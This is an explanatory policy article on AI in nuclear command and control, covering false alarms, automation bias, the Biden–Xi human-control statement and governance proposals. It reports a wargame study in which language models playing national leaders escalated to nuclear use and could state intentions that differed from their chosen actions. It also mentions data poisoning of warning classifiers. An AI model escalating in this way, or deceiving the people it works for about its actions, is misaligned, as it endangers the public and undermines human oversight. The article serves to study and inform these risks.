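# The Council on Strategic Risks on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

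## What is nuclear command and control, and why does the Council on Strategic Risks write about AI in it?

The Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) is a non-partisan security policy institute in Washington, DC. It works on nuclear and biological weapons, climate change as a security problem, and how these risks worsen one another. Its staff also work on artificial intelligence (AI) in national security, which bears on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. Most of the dispute over AI in NC3 is about the work that surrounds a launch decision. This work already depends on computers and may have to be done in a few minutes. Few people propose that software should make the decision itself.

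### The Council, its people and its fellowships

Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell founded CSR in 2017, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations directory of organisations that work on disaster risk. They had set up the Center for Climate and Security, now one of CSR's institutes, in 2010. CSR also hosts the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons, which works on nuclear questions, and the Converging Risks Lab, which studies risks that cut across sectors. AI in NC3 falls partly within the scope of each.

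Mallory Stewart has the longest record in nuclear diplomacy of anyone on CSR's staff. She is a lawyer who joined the State Department in 2002 and worked there on arms control and nonproliferation treaties. She is now CSR's chief executive officer and a senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, according to UNIDIR's *Mallory Stewart*. An earlier biography, Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart*, lists her as CSR's executive vice president and dates her term as assistant secretary of state for arms control, deterrence and stability from April 2022 to January 2025. She was therefore in office in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

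Caroline Baxter directs the Converging Risks Lab. She was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary of defense for force education and training from 2021 to 2024, and before that she worked at the RAND Corporation. Her work at the Lab covers AI and national security, as well as AI's effect on human cognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caroline Baxter*. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a list of fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says Kevin Cutright's work at CSR covers the cognitive benefits and risks of generative AI in national security, particularly how such systems should mostly support human judgment rather than replace it. Both people's work concerns how AI affects its users at least as much as whether its answers are correct.

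The Lab's most visible AI programme is a fellowship it runs with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the call for applications, which survives in MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, the fellowship is part of a joint project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The project aims to help decision-makers understand AGI well enough to protect national security from its dangers and make the most of its potential benefits. CSR wanted mid-career US citizens with about ten or more years of experience in diplomacy, defence, law, Congress, government or technical work. Applicants did not have to be AI specialists.

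The schedule ran from November 2025 to July 2026: six 90-minute classes, two scenario exercises, and a day of matrix games, in which players argue for the likely results of their moves instead of looking them up in a table of rules. The games were to explore escalation involving superintelligence and military integration. The call includes no nuclear topic, though the escalation games come close, as does the mention of arms control and verification among the desired backgrounds. It does include an argument about human control, that decision-makers must keep pace with the technology to keep the human "in the loop". On that view, requiring a person to approve each step achieves little if the person does not understand what the machine has done.

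CSR's other fellowship in this area, the AIxNuclear Research Fellowship, is a ten-month part-time programme with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. It pairs one AI specialist with one nuclear specialist, and each pair writes a report from open sources, which the two organisations publish. The Future of Life Institute has also issued a policy primer on AI in NC3 to identify measures that could prevent both deliberate and accidental nuclear war.

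### From the sensor to the order

Officials distinguish nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, which includes the equipment and communications that carry that authority. Most of the work is routine. Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist on technology and security, lists several NC3 functions in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a set of slides for the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs. Force management keeps the weapons safe and under continuous control. Situation monitoring tracks adversaries, world events and the readiness of one's own forces around the clock. Planning keeps the war plans up to date. US doctrine adds decision-making and force direction, which governments hope never to perform outside exercises.

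The American sequence for responding to a missile attack is the best documented. Satellites first detect the infrared glow of rocket engines, and can pick up a large missile within about a minute of launch. Several minutes later, once the missiles or their warheads have climbed above the horizon, ground-based radars can track them. Crews at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) then judge whether the signals show a real attack and how confident they are in that judgment. They also estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land.

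If the threat looks real, the Pentagon's command centre sets up a secure call with the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of the nuclear forces. The president hears the assessment and a short summary of the response options, most of which planners have prepared long before. The president may consult anyone but needs nobody's consent. To give an order, the president reads out a code to prove their identity. The command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message and transmits it by several routes. Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers check the message against codes they hold, and more than one person must act to carry it out. Silo-based missiles can launch within minutes of the order. Submarines take longer, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

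A missile launched from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take fifteen or fewer. Some of that time goes to detecting the launch, confirming it by radar, assessing it and convening the conference. More must be left at the end to transmit the order and launch the silo missiles before the warheads arrive. In public estimates, the president usually has about ten minutes to decide if the missile comes from Russia, and perhaps almost none if it comes from a nearby submarine.

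That deadline depends on a choice of posture as much as on physics. It applies only if the president wants to launch the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. Submarines at sea would survive, so the president could wait for the first explosions and still retaliate. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes between launch-on-warning and launch-under-attack postures. Usage varies between countries, but launch on warning generally means firing based on sensor data, while launch under attack implies firmer evidence that an attack is in progress.

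The main safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor based on different physical principles. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight on high cloud may trigger the satellite but should not affect the radar. If each system has a one in a thousand chance of reporting an attack on a given night when there is none, and the errors are independent, the chance that both will do so is one in a million. If a single fault can affect both, the chance may be close to one in a thousand, and the second sensor adds very little protection. Waiting for the radar also takes time, because it detects the missiles later than the satellite does, and neither sensor can show what the warheads contain or why someone fired them.

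An incident in 1979 shows both how the safeguard works and where it is weak. On 9 November, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, and interceptor aircraft took off. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Data from an exercise scenario had got into the live warning system. The sensors had worked, and the fault was in the computers between them and the people, where much of the proposed AI would go.

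### Where AI could enter

In nuclear command and control, "AI" can mean very different kinds of systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), a technical primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Much of the older kind follows rules written by engineers, such as raising an alarm if a signal passes a threshold for a set time. The Soviet Perimeter system, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, is the extreme case. By most accounts, once the leadership had activated it in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command, and if it found both, it would allow a small bunker crew to launch. Such a system can be disastrously wrong, but an engineer can read its rules and trace why it acted.

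Machine learning replaces the written rule with a statistical pattern that the software extracts from examples. It can detect differences that no engineer could specify, but it needs the right examples. Sensor analysis has plenty, because satellites have recorded test firings and space launches for decades. There has never been a nuclear attack between major powers, so a system that forecasts an adversary's intentions has to learn from exercises, simulations and crises that ended peacefully. Large language models, a kind of machine learning trained on vast amounts of text, can condense a hundred reports into a page or draft a list of options, but they can also write false statements as fluently as true ones.

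CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, sorts military AI into classification models, analytic and predictive models, generative AI, and autonomy. The table lists the possible uses of AI by step in the chain.

| Step | What AI could do there | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell a missile's plume from a fire, a reflection or a space launch | Classification |
| Assessment | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data; estimate numbers and targets | Classification, prediction |
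| Monitoring before a crisis | Forecast an adversary's moves from movements of forces and supplies | Prediction |
| Conference | Summarise the situation; draft, compare or rank options | Generative AI, prediction |
| Order and execution | Route messages around damaged links; flag corrupted or forged traffic | Classification, rule-based automation |
| Planning and upkeep | Revise war plans; predict which parts will fail | Prediction, generative AI |

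The last row gets the least attention and may be the easiest place to start. Lin's longer study, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), includes planning and predictive maintenance among the uses of machine learning in the nuclear enterprise. Wrongly predicting that a cooling pump will fail leads to an unnecessary repair, and engineers can check the prediction by inspecting the pump.

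Data fusion in the assessment step is a harder case. The sensors may remain physically independent while one model combines both data streams into a single assessment for the crew. An error in the model could then defeat the purpose of having two streams. The designers could avoid this by also showing the crew the raw data from each sensor, as the officers saw it in 1979, but a crew with three minutes may not check it.

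The conference step is also difficult because software can influence the outcome without recommending anything. Lin asks in the slides what "in the loop" would mean if a language model controlled every screen the president was using to learn about the attack. The president would still decide, but based on facts the model had selected. No known public CSR statement ranks these uses or says which ones the Council would allow.

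### Strategic Command's case, and what is known about actual use

The military argues for AI mainly on grounds of speed and volume. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes this testimony in support of a limited role for AI. Cotton had made a related argument in November 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. About two months later, the moderator of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* summarised it as a vision of using new technology to make the nuclear enterprise more efficient while the United States replaces its missiles, submarines and bombers and the NC3 systems that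 connect them.

The best version of this argument is that AI would allow more human judgment. Sensors and intelligence agencies produce more data than a staff can read in the time available. If software sorted that data in one minute instead of four, the president would have three more minutes to think, ask questions or wait for radar data.

The president might not get those minutes. "Accelerate" may mean that the staff work takes less time, or that the whole decision does. A government that can decide faster may come under pressure to do so, particularly if it believes that its rival already can. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general whom the Heritage Foundation also quotes, accepts that AI could be stabilising in some settings, but judges that the risks of significantly shorter decision timelines probably outweigh the benefits. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial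 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan adds that AI spread across the enterprise may give leaders false confidence in their information. Cotton's promise that AI will stay subordinate does not really address that worry, because subordinate AI can still give leaders misleading information.

Outside the armed forces, opinion leans towards Shanahan's side. In February 2025, Lin used the chatbot Perplexity to search for work on AI and nuclear weapons published since 2022, and it returned several hundred items. The prevailing view, excluding US military writing and articles on arms control and verification, was negative, mostly because of concern about strategic stability and accidental escalation. This is rough evidence, because chatbot searches are imprecise and people who see no problem have less reason to publish.

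There is little public evidence of AI actually being used in NC3. In 2025 Cotton spoke of what STRATCOM "will" do. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said that integration was under way but that the safety and security frameworks to manage it were not. The organisation, a Washington nonprofit, wants every nuclear-armed state to review its systems for failures that AI could introduce. Neither statement identifies a particular model or where in the chain it is used, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell a maintenance tool from one that helps judge whether an attack is real. Researchers do have some access to the people involved. In the summer of 2026, the nuclear policy team of the Institute for Security and Technology went to the command's Deterrence Symposium to meet practitioners and discuss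 its early findings on AI in NC3 (Cortino 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

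## What dangers does the Council see, and is a human in the loop enough?

The Council has no known publication setting out a position on AI in nuclear command. The fullest public account from anyone on its staff is a July 2025 interview with Mallory Stewart, then its executive vice president. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes her. She was at the University of Chicago at the time, where nuclear specialists were briefing Nobel laureates around the 80th anniversary of the first atomic test. She described how "we're looking at" AI, and "we" may mean the Council, but nothing in the interview presents her remarks as Council policy.

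Stewart named three dangers: AI that makes decisions, AI that is open to cyberattack, and AI that hallucinates, or produces false information as if it were true. She asked for as much risk reduction and resilience as possible, and then for people to re-evaluate and adapt "every single second". She did not want a ban, because cutting AI off entirely "is also a problem". She thought AI was harder to manage than nuclear weapons because its underlying capacity keeps developing, while a warhead's stays much the same even as arsenals change. That is a good reason for constant re-evaluation, since a test of one version of a model may reveal little about the next. She also feared that arms racing and the retreat from regulation would worsen all the challenges of AI.

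In the published remarks, Stewart does not explain how any of these dangers would lead to a launch. They could do so in quite different ways and would need quite different remedies.

### From a bad signal to a wrong order

An AI that orders a launch by itself is the simplest danger and probably the least likely. The guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives several reasons. A model would have no data from past nuclear wars to learn from, opponents could manipulate its inputs, and political leaders do not give away the most important decision of their lives. The commentary also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, and none concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests would not reveal a secret programme, but the point about leaders is persuasive. In the other dangers, the leader still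 makes the decision, but AI changes what the leader believes.

False alarms are the oldest of these dangers. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow, when the Soviet warning system reported five American intercontinental missiles. The alert came at the system's highest confidence level, according to Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, and protocol required Petrov to report it up the chain at once. He knew that the system was new and relatively untested, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he judged that the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. His superiors officially reprimanded him for not following protocol, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*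 (2025).

Petrov's reasons for doubt came from outside the machine. An officer in his place today might find it harder to question a neural network than a written rule. But a better classifier might have recognised the sunlight. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how US early-warning systems process, verify and present information. If so, refusing to use it would have a drawback, as Stewart suggests.

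How much a better detector would help depends on how rare attacks are. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from CSR. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be right about 1% of the time:

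0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01

If AI reduced false alarms tenfold, there would still be ten for each real attack. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| One detector | 1% |
| One detector with ten times fewer false alarms | 9% |
| The original detector and a second, independent one of equal quality, both raising the alarm | 99% |
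| The original detector alone, in a crisis where the chance of attack that day is one in 1,000 | 91% |

A second sensor therefore helps far more than a large improvement to the first, as long as the two stay independent. The one in 1,000 figure in the last row would come from intelligence assessments of the adversary's intentions, and if those assessments are wrong, a false alarm will look credible. So an AI system that isn't connected to a warning sensor can still affect how leaders interpret a warning by influencing those assessments.

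Cyberattack is one way to corrupt either kind of information. In data poisoning, an attacker adds altered examples to a model's training data so that it later classifies a harmless pattern as a launch or misses a real one. An attacker might also falsify the live data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* adds a risk that exists even when the warning data are accurate. The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, and a government whose conventional networks came under cyberattack might conclude that someone was trying to disable its nuclear forces, which would give it a reason to fire before it lost the ability to retaliate.

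A language model can hallucinate without any interference from an attacker. In preparing a briefing, it might falsely add that an adversary's missile submarines have left port. That error alone would hardly cause a launch, but it would make the leader think an attack was more likely, and a later sensor alarm would then seem much more convincing than it should.

Each of these errors is easier to catch with more time. The AI Frontiers commentary puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and argues that hypersonic boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, cut this to less than 10 minutes. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first days, and the Kennedy administration had time to drop them.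 In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin argue that current AI software could also speed up escalation and flood decision-makers with information, so a tool that is supposed to save time might leave them with less of it.

The person who should catch the machine's errors may also accept its output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. John Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, expects the ambiguity, stress and short deadlines of a crisis to make this bias stronger. The example above suggests that it could also grow as systems improve. One false alarm in 10,000 days is about one every 27 years, and one in 100,000 days is about one every 274 years. Most officers would never see the better detector fail during their careers, yet about nine in ten of its alarms would still be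 false.

### The judgment of the person in the loop

Caroline Baxter of CSR argues in *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a 2025 essay in Just Security, that regular use of generative AI may erode officials' critical thinking long before any crisis, and that national security work depends on such thinking. As a Pentagon official, she had as many as thirteen meetings between 8 am and 4 pm, and often read the papers for each one while walking to it. She writes that she could do the job because she could quickly relate large amounts of information to what she already knew.

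Research that Baxter cites suggests how this ability could fade. One study found that generative AI shifts its users' effort from gathering information and solving problems to checking and integrating the tool's output. Users also found it harder to notice when a task needed critical thought, especially if the task seemed minor and they trusted the tool. People who hand over all the minor tasks may then lack practice when a major one arrives. Baxter also mentions a small study which found that continuous exposure to AI might "deskill" endoscopists, the doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. Their work is perhaps the closest of her examples to a warning crew's, because both jobs involve watching a screen for something rare.

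Baxter writes in the first person about national security staff in general. Her only nuclear example is that officials have to decode China's nuclear signals. None of the studies she cites tested military crews, so applying them to nuclear command is an inference. Her proposals are also general. She wants schools to teach AI literacy, and policymakers to decide where AI should not be used and which skills the workforce can do without. No known publication by her colleague Kevin Cutright applies his work on generative AI to nuclear command either.

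Petrov was useful because he could doubt what his screen showed. If Baxter is right, a human in the loop will become a weaker safeguard over the years, even though the rule requiring one stays the same.

### What the rule leaves out

Human operators do not always disagree with a machine when they should. Chatham House points out that in 2003 the US Patriot missile defence system shot down several friendly aircraft with human operators in the loop. Both the Patriot crews and Petrov satisfied the rule that a person must act before the system can proceed. "Meaningful human control" is supposed to be a stronger standard that gives the person the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, but governments have not agreed on what it means. SIPRI found limited clarity about this term and about "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" (where a person supervises and can intervene) and "human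 control".

Shanahan accepts that a human must make the launch decision and thinks automated launch is fairly easy to prohibit. Writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its use in the systems around them "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more networks and sensors feed into them. An error in one model can pass to the next, and an analyst's chatbot summary may end up in a nuclear assessment without being labelled as AI-generated. Leaders could then be relying on AI without knowing it.

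Shanahan therefore wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also wants studies that trace how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, because there may be no time to ask in a crisis. He called the language models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for this kind of intelligence work. Models have improved a great deal since then, but his argument about hidden influence still applies because staff are likely to check a good model less often.

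In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, propose judging the whole system by its results. They would set a ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, for example one in 10,000,000 per year. They take the idea from civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Under this approach, the regulator sets the required outcome and engineers choose how to achieve it. Saltini and Pan think this suits AI because states will use AI in different ways and new models will fail in ways that no fixed list of rules can cover.

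The calculation would use an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan describe a tree that begins with hallucinated threat data, but they assign no probabilities to it. Suppose that such data appears once in ten years. Other systems fail to correct it one time in 100, operators then fail to check the source one time in 100, and leaders then order a strike based on it one time in 100. The annual risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000,000, which equals the whole allowance. If automation bias makes the operators miss the error one time in ten, the risk rises to one in a million. Both systems would satisfy a rule that only requires a human in the loop, although the second has ten times the risk.

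The proposal's weakness is that nobody knows these numbers. About eighty years without an accidental launch can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above roughly 4%, assuming that the risk has been constant. Any evidence that the risk is lower, down to one in 10,000,000, has to come from the model of the system, and Saltini and Pan concede that such methods assess human and organisational failures poorly. They also say that a pledge of human control is hard to verify, but a rival could hardly verify a calculated probability without seeing how the command system works. They accept that the exercise might prove infeasible, or show that even the lowest achievable risk is too high, but think it would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little the pledge guarantees. The event tree is probably more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying either one.

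The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature from the November issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Nobel laureates in Chicago had already suggested two concrete safeguards in their declaration, which asked nuclear-armed states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable and to require at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. The two-person rule would change the American system, in which the president needs nobody's consent. A second person might catch an error the first missed, but this is less likely if both are reading the same AI summary. More time would help against nearly every danger described above, whether or not AI is the cause.

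### The case for limited use, and the crisis simulations

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation agrees that humans must make the decisions, but he wants AI to advise them. He argues that nuclear strategy consists largely of predicting how an adversary will react in situations that have hardly ever occurred. He believes a model given profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed objectives and the position of all forces could estimate the likely responses to each American option. In his hypothetical example of a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island, the model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this estimate as one input among several. Peters concludes that it is irresponsible not to use AI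 if it can predict such things better than people can.

Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, makes a similar case about presidential decisions in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. Today, a president with only minutes to decide cannot consider much. A decision-support tool might help compare the military effects and civilian harm of alternative strikes more carefully, though this would still be worse than having hours or days with experienced advisers. But Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out the more creative ones.

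Peters's argument depends on its condition being met, and there have been too few nuclear crises to show whether a forecast of 2% should have been 10%. People in a briefing may also trust an exact figure more than they should. But human planners have no more evidence to work from, and a written estimate is at least easier to challenge than an unstated hunch.

The best-known evidence on how language models behave in such situations comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an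 intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

Peters cites the study as showing that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulated conflicts. In the paper's section on escalation, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing, whether or not either used a weapon. Still, Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Those rates imply that at least one side crossed it in 16 or more of the 21 games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen. No model picked any of the eight concession options.

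GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which the game ended and losses became final. It did not give the model less time to think, so the result does not support the worry about short decision times. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

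Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced these three. No humans played the same game for comparison. However, Payne cites 2024 work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China scenario. The models also acted as heads of state, a role Peters would not give them.

The models' forecasts bear more directly on Peters's proposal. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. In games with a deadline, the models made some serious mistakes. In two games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had a record of threats it did not carry out, predicted a milder move than the one that came, and lost, although the accident rule had made both moves more severe than GPT-5.2 had chosen. A commander would consult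 Peters's model at just such a moment, when an adversary may be about to depart from its past behaviour. Human analysts make this mistake too, and the Pentagon could test whether they make it more often by running wargames with human players before it relied on the model's percentages.

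## What did Biden and Xi agree, and what is it worth?

The best-known endorsement of the rule that a human must decide came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, two months before Biden left office. They issued no joint document, but each government published its own account of the meeting, and both accounts contain a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons.

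### The wording

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The English text of *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. Less than four hours later, the ministry published a spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed". The passages around this sentence differ more across the three texts.

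| Subject | White House readout | First Chinese account | Chinese spokesperson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | "Affirmed" | "Stressed" | "Affirmed" |
| Dealing with the risks of AI systems | Included | Absent | Included |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Included | Absent | Included |

Since the ministry added the two missing points so quickly, their absence from its first account probably does not signal a disagreement.

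The clause about nuclear weapons does not mention AI in any of the three texts and is connected to it only by appearing in a passage about AI. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves out early warning, the assessment of an attack and software that drafts the president's options. The texts do not define human control, provide no way to check it and create no legal obligation. If a president ordered a strike based on a mistaken AI-written assessment, the government could still say that a human had controlled the decision.

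The Lima sentence leaves "the decision" unclear, because it does not settle whether one human approval is enough for everything that follows. Two former Biden officials discuss this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, imagines a president who approves one option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region strike their targets without further approval. He is thinking about thirty years ahead, and no American nuclear delivery system works this way. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and technology policy, holds that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects that AI may make many of the later decisions.

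### From the 2022 commitment to Lima

The American policy goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2021 it recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, suggested such a pledge at the White House in the middle of that year. He recalls that Defense Department officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do otherwise. By his account, the pledge got into the Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's statement of nuclear policy, almost because those officials had bigger things to worry about.

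In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) records the pledge, which they made in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, uses similar wording and applies it to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

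The 2022 pledge includes the word "informing", which extends it to the warning crews, analysts and briefers who shape what a president believes. The Lima sentence has no equivalent. Software that assembled the president's briefing with nobody checking it would be compatible with Lima but would break the 2022 pledge. However, the three governments that made the pledge did not say how much human involvement is enough, and an officer who approved every summary after a glance might satisfy it.

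Bringing China in took longer. American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first nuclear arms control talks in nearly five years, but reached no specific result, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. Mallory Stewart, now CSR's chief executive, led the American side as assistant secretary of state. Her bureau sponsored a study of AI in NC3 by the Institute for Security and Technology. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior official in the bureau, publicly called on China and Russia to match the three-power pledge.

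Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI risk when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with China, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell told a conference in June 2024 that China did not want to discuss anything that might imply a limit on the growth of its arsenal, but he thought it might be willing to talk about AI (Washington Times, 2024).

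Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives the fullest account of the negotiation in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He says it took more than a year, even though hardly any reasonable person would argue for giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He says Chinese officials are sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would distance itself somewhat from Russia by negotiating with the United States. Diplomats and experts from both countries held a long session on AI risk in Geneva in 2024. It produced no significant results, but they identified some risks that needed more work.

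That September, the United States endorsed the outcome document of a summit on military AI in Seoul, and China did not. The document repeated the broad 2022 formula, including "informing". Two months later China accepted the narrower Lima sentence, which suggests that the United States got China's agreement partly by asking for less. But the Seoul document covered many other subjects, and China may have objected to one of those. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position, he replied only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one.

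No comment on the Lima statement by CSR, or by Stewart and her colleagues there, is known.

### A first norm or a free promise

In Lima, Sullivan defended the sentence as a basic principle the two countries could build on. He told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that they had never made such a statement before. He was concerned about the longer-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on almost anything in either field, and did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. McGuire also values the statement, because China so rarely says anything about nuclear policy. Vaddi counts getting the same sentence into both readouts as a win, but "wouldn't call it an agreement".

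The sceptical view is that a promise is worth little if nobody wants to break it. One expert who thought this was a good subject for talks told Breaking Defense in 2023 that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to want AI-controlled nuclear weapons. That made an agreement easier to reach, but it is also a reason to doubt that the agreement changed anyone's plans.

Neither side can check what the other does, either. Sullivan himself points out that missiles and warheads have signatures that inspectors can detect, whereas algorithms are hard to count and their uses are even harder to establish. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025), both governments have remained opaque about AI's role in NC3.

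To close the gap, the Arms Control Association calls in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* for a binding agreement on human control, backed by regular military reports on AI tools in nuclear operations and by independent audits. It also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. Audits would open some of a state's most secret systems to outsiders, so regular reports are a more realistic start. A government could describe which tasks it gives to software without revealing how the software works.

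### What a state might gain by automating

The sceptics assume that no government would want an automated launch system. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, think some might, and they explain and test their argument in a research note, *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

Their argument starts from the problem that if both sides could retaliate after a nuclear strike, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicidal, so the other side may not believe it. A leader can make the threat more believable by giving up some control. The standard comparison is with two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel is more likely to win, but also more likely to die. A computer programmed to launch would also make the threat more believable, because the consequences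 would not deter it unless someone had programmed it to take them into account.

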